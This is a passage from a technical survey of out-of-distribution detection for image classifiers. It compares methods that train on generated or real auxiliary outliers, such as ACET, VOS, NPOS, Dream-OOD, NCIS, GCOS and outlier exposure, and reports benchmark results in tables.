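| Digits 0 to 4 | Digits 5 to 9 | 18.2% | 21.9% | 23.0% |

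The sphere has as many dimensions as an image has pixels, and its radius is the distance from the origin to the farthest training image. Most points on it are not valid images. Evaluating the model on these points shows whether the uncertainty it learned near the data extends into the rest of the space, which it did when the model had the reject class.

The method gave no benefit on digits 5 to 9, the unfamiliar inputs most like the known data, which come from the same dataset and have the same handwriting style. Ordinary training did slightly better on them. The GAN did worse than ordinary training in five of the six rows, which casts further doubt on how well the GAN method generalises beyond the tests of Lee and colleagues.

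Vernekar and colleagues also use their method to estimate how many samples are needed at the edge of the data. A digit image has 784 pixels and its code has 8 coordinates, which leaves 776 independent directions off the surface. A random unit vector among them typically has a component of only 0.036 along any one direction, so covering them all would take a great many samples for every training image. In practice a few per image were enough, evidently because the classifier generalised from some directions to others, at least on small greyscale images. Vernekar and colleagues left colour photographs to future work.

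### Searching for confident mistakes

Placing samples at the edge of the data does not show whether the model is still overconfident elsewhere. An alternative is to search for inputs on which the model is wrongly confident and train on those.

*Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018) trains a generator to maximise the classifier's confidence while producing inputs that the discriminator identifies as unreal. The classifier then learns to be uncertain on those inputs, and the generator has to find new ones. If a digit classifier confidently labels a patch of static as a "2", this generator learns to produce that static, whereas the generator of Lee and colleagues learns to avoid it.

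Sricharan and Srivastava trained both kinds of generator on handwritten characters. The edge-seeking generator produced what looked like whole characters. The confidence-seeking one produced well-defined fragments, and the classifier trained with it detected clothing images almost as well as a classifier that had used clothing images as its auxiliary set. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the confidence-seeking generator gave an AUROC about 12% higher on average than the edge-seeking one. The paper is short and presents most results as graphs, so it is hard to tell how robust the gain is.

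A search corrects only the mistakes it finds. In the one-dimensional network, a search would next find the confident answer at x = 20. No value of the weight w makes that network undecided everywhere beyond its data, so the search would always find another confident point. A larger network could correct more of these points, but the theorem about ReLU networks would still apply.

### Adversarial noise

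Hein and colleagues search near random noise. They generate noise images, half by shuffling the pixels of training images and half at random, and smooth them. In each training step, they start from a noise image z and look for the most confident point u that differs from it by at most 0.3 in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss is

L_in + λ · E_z[ max over u of log maxₖ qₖ(u) ],

where L_in is the usual classification loss. Minimising the second part lowers the confidence at the worst point found near each noise image. Hein and colleagues call the method adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). They compare it with training on the same noise without a search.

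The table shows the mean confidence of CIFAR-10 classifiers, where 0.1 is complete uncertainty. The search at test time took 200 steps, compared with 40 in training.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise without a search | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Most confident point found near the noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
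| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

After training on noise without a search, the classifier was completely uncertain about new noise images but almost certain about points close to them. The uncertainty did not spread reliably even to the nearest inputs. The digit classifier was an exception and stayed uncertain near noise without a search. ACET largely fixed the problem near noise, and both methods helped with house numbers, but neither changed the confidence on CIFAR-100 images, which resemble the known data much more than noise does.

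Hein and colleagues also repeated their noise-scaling test to see how far the effect reached. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 with ordinary training to 45.3 with ACET for CIFAR-10, and from 1.5 to 3 × 10^15 for digits, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. How far the uncertainty extended beyond the auxiliary inputs therefore varied enormously between datasets, but it always ended somewhere, as the theorem predicts.

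### Adversarial training of epistemic uncertainty

Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, use a search to train ensemble disagreement. Each ensemble has five networks that keep dropout on when they predict, so repeated predictions give a spread of answers. The epistemic uncertainty is

U(x) = H[average prediction] − average of H[each prediction],

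where H is entropy. It is zero if all the predictions agree, even if they agree that an image is ambiguous.

MOD-Adv, the adversarial variant of Maximizing Overall Diversity, starts its search from random inputs. Everett and colleagues start from training images:

1. Draw a distance ε between 0 and 0.02 at random.
2. Change every pixel of a training image x by ε in the direction that lowers U, which gives an image x′.
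3. Penalise the squared difference between (U(x′) − U(x)) / log K and ε/0.02, where K is the number of classes.

An image moved half the maximum distance should therefore gain half the maximum uncertainty. The method needs no outside images or noise.

Everett and colleagues evaluated the method at false alarm rates below 1%, because users stop trusting a system that raises too many false alarms. They used a version of AUROC restricted to that range, in which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a digit classifier, the score for detecting clothing images rose from 0.62 to 0.92, and the score for detecting Gaussian noise rose from 0.53 to 1.00. For a house-number classifier, the score for detecting CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.75 to 0.97.

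These results are the best evidence that uncertainty can spread outwards. Training changed each pixel in the digit images by at most 2% of its range, yet the ensemble became uncertain about images of noise and clothing, which are much farther from the digits.

The spread was weaker for ensembles trained on photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the score against house numbers fell from 0.75 to 0.68. With 200 ImageNet classes, the score against another collection of object images rose only from 0.53 to 0.58, although the score against noise rose from 0.67 to 0.91. Accuracy on the known classes fell by 5% for CIFAR-10 and 7% for the ImageNet classes. This drop is not surprising, since a photograph with such small changes still shows the same object, but the model has to become less sure about it. Training time on the ImageNet classes rose from 14 to 39 GPU-hours.

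All these searches can use only inputs that some procedure can construct. The same limitation comes up in discussions of AI alignment as an objection to this kind of training, because developers may be unable to sample all the relevant uncertain inputs. For example, they may not know exactly what the model will encounter in deployment. One suggested alternative is relaxed adversarial training, which replaces concrete inputs with descriptions of situations that nobody can yet generate, but it has its own difficulties.

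### Low confidence by construction

Meinke and Hein avoid relying on samples for distant inputs by changing the architecture. An ordinary network has to learn the density-weighted optimum of the confidence loss from examples. Meinke and Hein build it into the model:

qₖ(x) = [p̂_in(x)·cₖ(x) + λ·p̂_out(x)/K] / [p̂_in(x) + λ·p̂_out(x)].

Here cₖ(x) is the probability that an ordinary classifier assigns to class k, and p̂_in and p̂_out are estimated densities of the known data and the auxiliary inputs. Each estimate is a sum of 100 Gaussians. The classifier and the density estimates are trained together, with a large collection of small photographs as the auxiliary inputs.

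The guarantee comes from one constraint, that every auxiliary bump be at least twice as wide as the widest data bump. Narrow bumps fade faster than wide ones, so the ratio p̂_in/p̂_out approaches zero far from the data. Every class probability then approaches 1/K, however confident the classifier is.

A one-dimensional example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose there are ten classes, λ = 1, and both densities are Gaussian with the same centre, with standard deviations of 1 for the data and 2 for the auxiliary inputs. The ratio of the data density to the auxiliary density at distance r from the centre is 2e^(−0.375r²). If the classifier is always 100% confident, the combined model's confidence is 70% at the centre, 15.8% at a distance of 3 and 10.0% at a distance of 5.

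Meinke and Hein prove a formula for the distance beyond which confidence stays within any chosen margin of 1/K. They also bound the confidence over a whole ball of radius R. To do this, they take the distance from the ball's centre to each bump and assume the worst case for any point in the ball, with every data bump R closer and every auxiliary bump R farther away.

They used these balls to compare their model with others. Around each of 200 noise images, they took the largest ball in which their model's confidence could not exceed 1.1 times that of a completely uncertain prediction. For each model, they then searched the ball for an input on which the model was more confident than on a typical known image. The table gives the share of searches that succeeded. Outlier exposure is training on large sets of real auxiliary data.

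| Known data | GAN of Lee and colleagues | Outlier exposure | ACET | Density model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 43.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clothing | 99.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| House numbers | 0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.5% | 100% | 3.5% | 0% |

The test favours the density model, which could not fail because its own guarantee determined the balls. The results for the other methods are more informative. Models trained at the edge of the data with a GAN and models trained on varied photographs both still made confident mistakes close to plain noise. ACET made few, although in this comparison its training searched around varied photographs instead of noise.

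The guarantee brought no advantage over outlier exposure on ordinary test images. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the density model's AUROC was 98.2% against house numbers, compared with 98.8% for outlier exposure, and 94.2% against CIFAR-100, compared with 95.3%. The guarantee covers only distant inputs, and letters are too close to digits for it to apply. For digits against letters, the density model's AUROC was 92.0%, compared with 95.8% for outlier exposure and 89.2% for ordinary training.

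### Certified bounds nearer the data

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) acknowledge in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* that the density model gives no guarantee for inputs close to the known data, because Gaussian mixtures are too simple for complex images.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) offers guarantees nearer the data with a method called GOOD. It uses interval bound propagation, which follows a range of possible values through the network. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every layer gives an upper limit on the classifier's confidence under any small change to an image, and training lowers that limit on auxiliary inputs. The resulting digit classifier had guaranteed low confidence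 around images of letters, although its training data included no letters.

The intervals widen from layer to layer, so the method needs fairly shallow networks. Meinke and colleagues put its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 91%, far below that of the best classifiers. They therefore apply interval bounds only to a separate detector, which estimates p(in|x), the probability that an input is in-distribution.

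The model's output moves from an unrestricted classifier's probabilities towards equal probabilities for all classes as p(in|x) falls, as in the optimum of the confidence loss. An upper limit on p(in|x) therefore also limits the confidence. With ten classes, if p(in|x) is at most 5% for every small change to an image, confidence is at most 0.05 + 0.95/10 = 14.5%. Meinke and colleagues force all the weights in the detector's last layer to be negative to prevent overconfidence far from the data. The hidden values feeding that layer grow with distance, and negative weights ensure that this growth can only lower p(in|x).

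The guarantee depends on the detector being cautious about rating images as familiar. Adding a larger constant to its output makes it rate known images as more familiar and can improve ordinary detection, but weakens the guarantee. Meinke and colleagues set this constant separately because, if it were learned, training would keep raising it to increase confidence on the labelled data until no guarantee was left.

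The certificates near the data also apply to one input at a time. Each starts from an image already known to be unfamiliar and covers only small changes to it. If the detector mistakes a new kind of letter for a digit, the calculation returns a high limit for that letter, and the model may still classify it confidently.

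## Generating outliers in a network's feature space

A classifier condenses each input before it computes the class scores. The WideResNet that researchers often use for CIFAR-10 turns 3,072 pixel values into 128 features in its last hidden layer. Halving the largest gap between samples takes about 2^128 times as many points in this feature space, compared with 2^3,072 in pixel space. Both numbers are out of reach, but the edge of the known data is easier to find in feature space because training has already gathered images of the same class into clusters.

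### Virtual Outlier Synthesis

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, generate outliers as feature vectors and never produce an image. Their method, Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), repeats these steps during training:

1. Store the features of recent training examples, 1,000 for each class.
2. Fit a Gaussian to each class. Every class has its own mean, but all classes share one estimate of how the features vary.
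3. Draw 10,000 vectors from each Gaussian and keep the least likely one as a virtual outlier v.
4. Pass v through the last layer to get its class scores and its energy E(v).
5. Train a small network φ to tell virtual outliers from real examples by their energy.

If s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(φ(E(x)))) is the estimated probability that x is in-distribution, the added loss is a positive weight times

−E_in[log s(x)] − E_virtual[log(1 − s(v))].

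Like the energy margin, this loss separates the energies of the two groups, but it has no margins to tune. Throughout this section, FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts. In a test on driving scenes, it was 44.3% with this loss, 54.3% with margins and 53.0% with a reject class.

Step 3 discards almost every draw because most draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell around its centre. In two dimensions, a typical draw lies 1.2 standard deviations from the centre, and the least likely of 10,000 lies about 4.3 away. With 128 features, the distances are 11.3 and about 14. If the features are Gaussian, a virtual outlier is only about a quarter farther out than an ordinary training example.

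Du and colleagues designed VOS mainly for object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a picture. A detector for driving scenes might confidently give a moose one of the labels it was trained on. The table shows results for a detector of 20 everyday object classes, tested on pictures that contain none of those classes.

| Source of the training outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy of an ordinary detector) | 83.7% |
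| Real photographs, with the confidence loss | 90.2% |
| VOS | 88.7% |
| Gaussian noise in feature space | 86.0% |
| Images from a GAN | 83.7% |
| Image regions that the detector rated as background | 77.3% |
| Real features with Gaussian noise added | 68.0% |

Using noise unrelated to the data as outliers improved detection almost half as much as VOS did, so careful placement of outliers explains only part of the benefit. Adding noise to real features made detection worse than using no outliers, probably because many of the noisy copies still looked like known objects.

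VOS also helped ordinary image classifiers. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, it lowered mean FPR95 over six sets of unfamiliar images from 33.0% to 24.9%. But a virtual outlier enters the network at its last layer, so training on it cannot directly change how the earlier layers turn an unfamiliar image into features.

### Neighbours instead of a Gaussian

Real clusters of features may be curved or lopsided, in which case a Gaussian puts the edge in the wrong place. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, replace it with distances between neighbouring examples. Their method, NPOS, works as follows:

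1. Scale every feature vector to length 1 and measure its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training data.
2. Select the examples with the largest distances, which lie where the data are sparse.
3. Draw several candidates from a narrow Gaussian around each selected example, and keep the candidate that is farthest from its own k-th nearest training example.
4. Train a small network to separate these candidates from real features.

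The steps approximate rejection sampling, which would add noise to randomly chosen examples and keep only the results in regions of low estimated density. Most of those results would fall in dense regions and be discarded, so NPOS starts from examples at the edge of the data. A separate loss pulls the features of each class towards a common prototype, which makes the clusters more compact.

On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, NPOS had an FPR95 of 5.8% and VOS had 19.2%. Both started from CLIP, a network already trained to match images with captions, which reached 24.7% without any training on the 100 classes. Later researchers used a smaller network, a ResNet-34, and measured 44.0% for NPOS and 49.0% for VOS on the same four collections of unfamiliar images. The choice of network therefore affected FPR95 far more than the choice between NPOS and VOS.

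### Turning feature vectors into pictures

Outliers that exist as images can train the whole network, and people can look at them. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, make such images with Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model that generates pictures from text. A prompt such as "a photo of a jellyfish" reaches the model as a series of vectors, including one for the word "jellyfish". Their method, Dream-OOD, replaces that vector with one that stands for no known class:

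1. Train an image encoder so that the features of each training image point in the same direction as the vector for its class name.
2. Use the NPOS procedure to choose outlying vectors in this shared space.
3. Put each outlying vector in the prompt in place of the class name, and generate a picture.
4. Train a new classifier on the known data and the generated pictures, with the loss from VOS.

Du and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures per class, or 100,000 in all. As they increased the noise in the second step, the pictures looked less like jellyfish and more like unrelated things. A moderate amount of noise worked best, because pictures very unlike the known classes did little to help the classifier learn where those classes end.

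Generating pictures of other real objects worked less well. Training with pictures generated from the names of the 900 ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-100 gave an AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 92.0% for Dream-OOD and 89.5% for the energy score of a classifier trained without outliers.

Dream-OOD doesn't need outliers collected for the task, but it relies on outside data through Stable Diffusion, which was trained on about 5 billion captioned images. The images it generates therefore contain information that the 100 known classes don't.

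### Finding the edge more precisely

Dream-OOD does not guarantee that a vector outside the encoder's clusters will produce an unfamiliar picture. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) therefore uses the diffusion model to determine the vectors. For each training image, its method, NCIS, starts with the vector for the class name and adjusts it so that the diffusion model reconstructs that image better.

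The resulting vectors form a curved cloud for each class. NCIS straightens these clouds with an invertible network that can bend the space but preserves its volume, so training cannot succeed by squashing every vector to the same point. It then fits a Gaussian to each straightened cloud, samples from the unlikely regions, maps the samples back and generates pictures from them. The results included a leopard-print boot in place of a leopard, and a green clay hamster.

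Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, search for the boundaries between known classes instead. They begin with the same kind of encoder as Dream-OOD and move each training example's features in small steps that increase the classification loss. They measure distance to the boundary by the number of steps before the predicted class changes. They then select the 5% of examples with the fewest steps, move their features across the boundary and two steps further, and decode the results into pictures.

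The table compares the methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, using a ResNet-34 for all of them. The unfamiliar images are scenes and textures, plus house numbers for CIFAR-100 and plants for ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-100, the methods from VOS onwards kept accuracy on the known classes within about one percentage point of ordinary training.

| Method | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC | ImageNet-100: FPR95 | ImageNet-100: AUROC |
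|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, no outliers | 80.2% | 76.5% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, no outliers | 74.3% | 79.5% | 41.4% | 91.2% |
| GAN of Lee and colleagues | 87.4% | 69.2% | 85.4% | 67.0% |
| VOS | 74.0% | 79.5% | 49.0% | 90.0% |
| NPOS | 46.7% | 85.9% | 44.0% | 89.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3% | 90.2% | 38.8% | 92.0% |
| NCIS | 10.8% | 97.5% | 33.9% | 93.3% |
| BOOD | 10.7% | 97.4% | 35.4% | 92.4% |

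On CIFAR-100, NCIS and BOOD cut Dream-OOD's error by almost three quarters. On ImageNet-100 the gains were only 3 to 5 percentage points, and a nearest-neighbour detector that used no outliers beat both VOS and NPOS.

### The effect of resizing

Doorenbos and colleagues found a cause of the CIFAR-100 gains that has little to do with where the outliers lie. CIFAR-100 images are only 32 pixels wide, so generated pictures have to be shrunk before training. Copying the nearest pixel and averaging neighbouring pixels ("bilinear" resizing) leave different traces in the small image. The researchers changed one part of the procedure at a time, using 6,400 generated outliers:

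| Resizing | How outlying vectors were chosen | Source of the vectors | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest pixel | NPOS | Dream-OOD encoder | 48.8% |
| Bilinear | NPOS | Dream-OOD encoder | 33.5% |
| Bilinear | Gaussian, clouds not straightened | Dream-OOD encoder | 29.5% |
| Bilinear | Gaussian, clouds not straightened | Diffusion model | 20.2% |
| Bilinear | Gaussian, clouds straightened | Diffusion model | 18.6% |
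| Both, chosen at random | Gaussian, clouds straightened | Diffusion model | 12.8% |

The two changes in resizing accounted for 21 of the 36 percentage points gained. Taking vectors from the diffusion model contributed 9 points, and straightening the clouds contributed less than 2. Performance dropped sharply when training and test images were resized differently, so Doorenbos and colleagues concluded that such detectors rely more on low-level image statistics than on what a picture shows.

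NCIS still beat Dream-OOD when both used the same resizing, so better vectors help. But a benchmark result can improve by 15 points without any change in what the outliers depict. Resizing might also have contributed to BOOD's gain, since it was likewise much larger on the small images.

### When a generated outlier shows a known class

BOOD's reliance on class boundaries creates a different problem. The digits on the far side of the boundary between 4s and 9s are ordinary 9s, and those on the boundary are ambiguous, so neither group is a new kind of object. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that too many extra steps can carry an example into another known class, and that the encoder may incorrectly determine whether an example has crossed the boundary.

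They also show that mislabelled outliers can do serious damage. When they selected examples near the boundary but decoded them without pushing them across, AUROC fell to 7.8%. The classifier had learned to treat pictures of known classes as outliers, so it nearly always ranked test images of known classes as more outlier-like than the real outliers.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, accept that a generator trained on known images will sometimes produce them. Their method, ATOL, uses the generated images to set up a practice task with its own "known" and "novel" groups. The images come from random codes, the short lists of numbers that the generator takes as input:

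1. Place one Gaussian for each class in the space of codes. Codes in the dense regions produce the practice-known images, each with a class label.
2. Draw other codes uniformly from outside the dense regions. These produce the practice-novel images.
3. Train the generator to preserve distances, so that codes from separate regions produce separate sets of images.
4. Train the classifier on the real data and the practice task together, and make the features of practice-known images match those of real known images.

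Zheng and colleagues prove that the practice-novel images are reliable outliers under two conditions. The practice-known and practice-novel images must not overlap, and the practice-known images must have the same distribution of features as the real known images. If the classifier also performs the practice task almost perfectly, it separates the practice-novel features from the practice-known ones. Since the practice-known features match the real known features, the practice-novel features must lie away from the real known features too.

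The result holds even if a practice-novel image looks like a horse and "horse" is a known class. The classifier then has to separate that image from real horses by some other property, which may not help it recognise real novel images. The proof covers only the generated outliers and doesn't establish that real unfamiliar images will have similar features. In practice, the two feature distributions also match only approximately.

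In experiments, ATOL nevertheless lowered mean FPR95 by 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 18 on CIFAR-100 and 21 on ImageNet, compared with the surface method of Vernekar and colleagues.

### Leaving the cluster where the data barely vary

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) returns to outliers that exist only as features. Its method, GCOS, resembles the off-surface sampling of Vernekar and colleagues but works in the last hidden layer. It finds the directions that account for 90% of the variation in a class's features, then moves from the class mean μ along one of the remaining directions, v, to the point μ + αv.

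GCOS chooses α so that the outlier's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, falls between the 95th and 99th percentiles for examples held out from training. This range is meant to exclude outliers that are too easy or too hard to separate. But the rule controls only the total distance. If the 128 features were independent and Gaussian, an outlier that deviated in a single direction would have to lie about 13 standard deviations out in that direction, much farther than any real example.

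Karzanov and Detyniecki focus on near OOD inputs because they consider house numbers and textures unrealistic tests for a classifier of animals and vehicles. Their tasks use digits in unfamiliar colours, unseen dog breeds, defective industrial parts, and eye diseases absent from the training data of a model that grades diabetic eye damage. The table gives AUROC.

| Method | Digits | Dogs | Defects | Eye diseases | Mean |
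|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 85.6% | 88.4% | 94.9% | 69.7% | 84.6% |
| VOS | 94.7% | 99.3% | 80.4% | 70.5% | 86.2% |
| Dream-OOD | 96.0% | 79.0% | 94.7% | 73.4% | 85.8% |
| NCIS | 96.7% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 92.0% |
| GCOS, main result | 99.5% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 93.5% |
| GCOS, mean of five runs | 92.9% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 76.6% | 91.4% |

It is unclear whether GCOS or NCIS performs better. GCOS ranks first in the main results, but its mean over five runs is slightly below the NCIS figure, and there is no five-run mean for NCIS to compare it with. GCOS's main results and five-run means differ more on FPR95. The main results are 1% on the digits and 0% on the dogs, while the five-run means are 23.5% and 24.0%.

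GCOS did worse than Gaussian outliers with the VOS loss when the known data was CIFAR-10 (a mean FPR95 of 43.3% against 36.0%) or CIFAR-100 (72.5% against 67.5%). The older methods were also inconsistent on the near tasks. VOS greatly improved detection with dogs but made the detection of defects much worse, while Dream-OOD made detection with dogs worse.

### Directions that the energy score ignores

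Most of these methods judge an input by its energy, which depends on the features only through the class scores. *FEVER-OOD* (2025) analyses the directions in feature space that leave the energy unchanged. A small example shows how they arise. Suppose a network has three features, a, b and c, and two classes with the scores

f₁ = a − c and f₂ = b − c.

Inputs with features (5, 0, 0) and (105, 100, 100) both have the scores 5 and 0, and so the same energy and class probabilities, although their features are far apart. Adding the same amount to all three features doesn't change the scores.

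When a last layer turns m features into K scores, there are at least m − K independent directions in which the features can change without changing the scores. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 128 features and 10 scores, there are at least 118. A virtual outlier that differs from a known example only in those directions has the same energy as that example, so the VOS loss can separate the two only by changing the weights of the last layer. The new weights will also leave at least 118 directions that don't affect the scores.

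A detector that measures distances between features doesn't have this blind spot, which may be one reason nearest-neighbour scores remain competitive. Using fewer features would also leave fewer ignored directions, but could discard information about unfamiliar inputs.

### How much of the coverage problem remains

A space with 128 dimensions is still far too large to fill with outliers. If a class's features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, its virtual outliers lie about 14 units from its centre. For a new point at the same distance from the centre, the nearest of a million such outliers is typically about 15 units away. The new point is then closer to the centre of the class than to any of the outliers that are supposed to represent its surroundings.

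VOS can work despite this because it has little left to learn. With 128 features and ten classes, the last layer has 1,290 parameters, and the small network φ takes only the energy as input. As with Sipple's sensor readings, a modest number of outliers can determine such a simple boundary, though the boundary may be too simple for the unfamiliar inputs that occur in practice.

More samples also cannot restore information that the features have lost. If a classifier of cows and camels relies only on the colour of the ground, a horse on grass gets the same features as a cow, and no choice of outliers in that feature space can separate the two. Decoded pictures partly solve this problem because they pass through the whole network, which can learn new features from them, but only for the kinds of novelty that the generator produces.

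The eye diseases in the GCOS tests may be a case of this. Training a network to grade diabetic damage does little to make it represent the signs of glaucoma. Even in its main result, GCOS accepted 73% of the images of other diseases at the threshold that accepted 95% of the known ones.

VOS most likely did so much better on ImageNet-100 with CLIP than with a ResNet-34 because features learned from broader data lose less information. CLIP learned its features from hundreds of millions of captioned images, and Dream-OOD, NCIS and BOOD make their pictures with a generator trained on billions. So the best results with generated outliers depend on large collections of real images, although none of these methods uses such a collection directly as its auxiliary set.

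## Using real unlabelled data instead of generated examples

Outlier exposure uses a large, varied collection of real inputs as the auxiliary set. Developers don't have to choose where in the input space to place outliers, because photographs from the web already fall in the small region that contains most photographs.

### The original experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues took already trained classifiers and fine-tuned most of them for 10 epochs with the confidence loss. They set the penalty's weight λ to 0.5, low enough to have a negligible effect on accuracy. They fine-tuned classifiers of very small images on 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web, after removing every image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets. For larger images, they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, after removing the 1,000 classes of standard ImageNet. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they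 did not tune any settings on the kinds of images used for testing.

The table shows averages over many sets of unfamiliar images. FPR95 here is the share of known images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Known data | FPR95, ordinary training | FPR95, outlier exposure | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
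| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

The tests included 200 unfamiliar images for every 1,000 known ones. At the CIFAR-10 rates, an ordinary classifier that flags 190 of the 200 unfamiliar images also flags 349 known ones, so only 35% of the images it flags are unfamiliar. After outlier exposure, a classifier that flags the same number of unfamiliar images flags 95 known ones, which raises the share to 67%. These are early results from 2018 and don't show what current detectors achieve.

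The gains extended to images very unlike the auxiliary photographs. For the house-number classifier, FPR95 fell from 11.4% to 0.3% on emoji-like icons and from 6.4% to 0.1% on letters. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, it fell from 14.4% to 0.7% on Gaussian noise. However, these figures are averages over typical images. Meinke and Hein searched near noise for the worst case and always found a confident mistake in models trained this way.

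Hendrycks and colleagues also tried auxiliary inputs that were easier to produce. When they used images with added noise as outliers, the classifier memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and got no better at detecting new kinds of unfamiliar image. Hafner and colleagues had succeeded with noisy copies, but on problems with one or eight input variables.

Lee and colleagues' GAN, which generates samples near the edge of the known data, did little better than noise. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, FPR95 was 32.3% for an ordinary network, 37.3% for one trained with the GAN, and 11.8% after fine-tuning the GAN-trained network on real photographs. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 66.6%, 66.2% and 49.0%. The GAN did raise AUROC by about two percentage points on both datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues used the GAN code's default settings instead of tuning them for each test set, which probably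 explains part of the difference from the original results.

Real photographs can also correct a failure of density models. PixelCNN++, a network that estimates the probability density of an image, gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images after training on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC for detecting house numbers was therefore only 15.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it with the loss

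max(0, D + NLL(x_in) − NLL(x_out)),

where NLL is the negative log-likelihood and D is the number of pixels. The loss is zero once the auxiliary image x_out is less likely than the known image x_in by the margin D. AUROC rose to 75.8% on house numbers, and from 65.8% to 83.7% on average over eight test sets. The average hides a weak result on near outliers, since AUROC for CIFAR-100 images reached only 68.5%.

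### Quantity, variety and closeness

The size of the auxiliary collection mattered little. Fine-tuning was so brief that it often used only about 1% of the 80 million images, and cutting the collection to 50,000 images made detection only negligibly worse.

Variety in the auxiliary data mattered more. Hendrycks and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as the auxiliary set. They measured AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a detector flags most of the unfamiliar images and few of the images it flags are familiar. Random scoring would give about 17% in these tests.

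| Auxiliary images for CIFAR-10 | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| 10 classes of CIFAR-100 | 78.5% |
| 30 classes of CIFAR-100 | 85.1% |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | 85.3% |

Adding CIFAR-100 classes beyond the first 30 barely helped, which suggests that the remaining classes are too similar to those 30 to add much. The main experiments gave 59.2% without auxiliary images and 90.5% with the web collection. The web collection's higher score suggests that other photographs could still improve the result.

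The emoji result shows that the auxiliary images don't have to resemble the unfamiliar test images. Using images closer to the known data has mixed effects. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the auxiliary images that were hardest for the classifier, it became better at detecting the most difficult outliers but slightly worse at detecting noise. Near outliers therefore can't entirely replace far ones, because uncertainty at the edge of the known data doesn't always spread to inputs farther away.

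### The same auxiliary set can succeed or fail

A narrow auxiliary set can work badly, as Lee and colleagues found when they used CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers as auxiliary sets for each other. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images detected when the detector accepts 95% of the known ones, first with ordinary training and then with the auxiliary set.

| Unfamiliar images | House-number classifier, CIFAR-10 as auxiliary set | CIFAR-10 classifier, house numbers as auxiliary set |
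|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the auxiliary images | 47.4% → 99.9% | 13.7% → 99.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.0% → 100.0% | 13.6% → 9.9% |
| LSUN scenes | 46.3% → 100.0% | 14.0% → 10.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 56.1% → 100.0% | 2.8% → 3.3% |

Both classifiers learned to recognise their own auxiliary set almost perfectly, so success on that set is little evidence of how well a classifier handles other unfamiliar images. The classifiers treat those images differently because their training data favour different rules. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the simplest way to reduce the loss is to become uncertain whenever an image shows a house number. A bedroom or a dog from Tiny ImageNet looks more like the known photographs than like a house number, so the classifier stays confident. The house-number classifier is trained to be uncertain about aeroplanes, frogs, ships and other varied photographs, and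 confident only about digits on walls, so a rule that accepts only house numbers fits its training data well.

Coverage therefore depends on the known data as well as on the auxiliary set. CIFAR-10 was varied enough to surround images of house numbers. But when Hendrycks and colleagues used it as the auxiliary set for a CIFAR-100 classifier, detection hardly improved, because ten classes of object cannot represent everything outside a hundred other classes.

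### When a few dozen photographs are enough

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, found that some tasks need far fewer than 50,000 outliers. Their tasks have only one known class, so a model might train on pictures of dragonflies and then have to distinguish new dragonflies from 29 other kinds of object. The researchers trained an ordinary two-way classifier to separate the known class from random photographs, none of which showed the 29 other classes.

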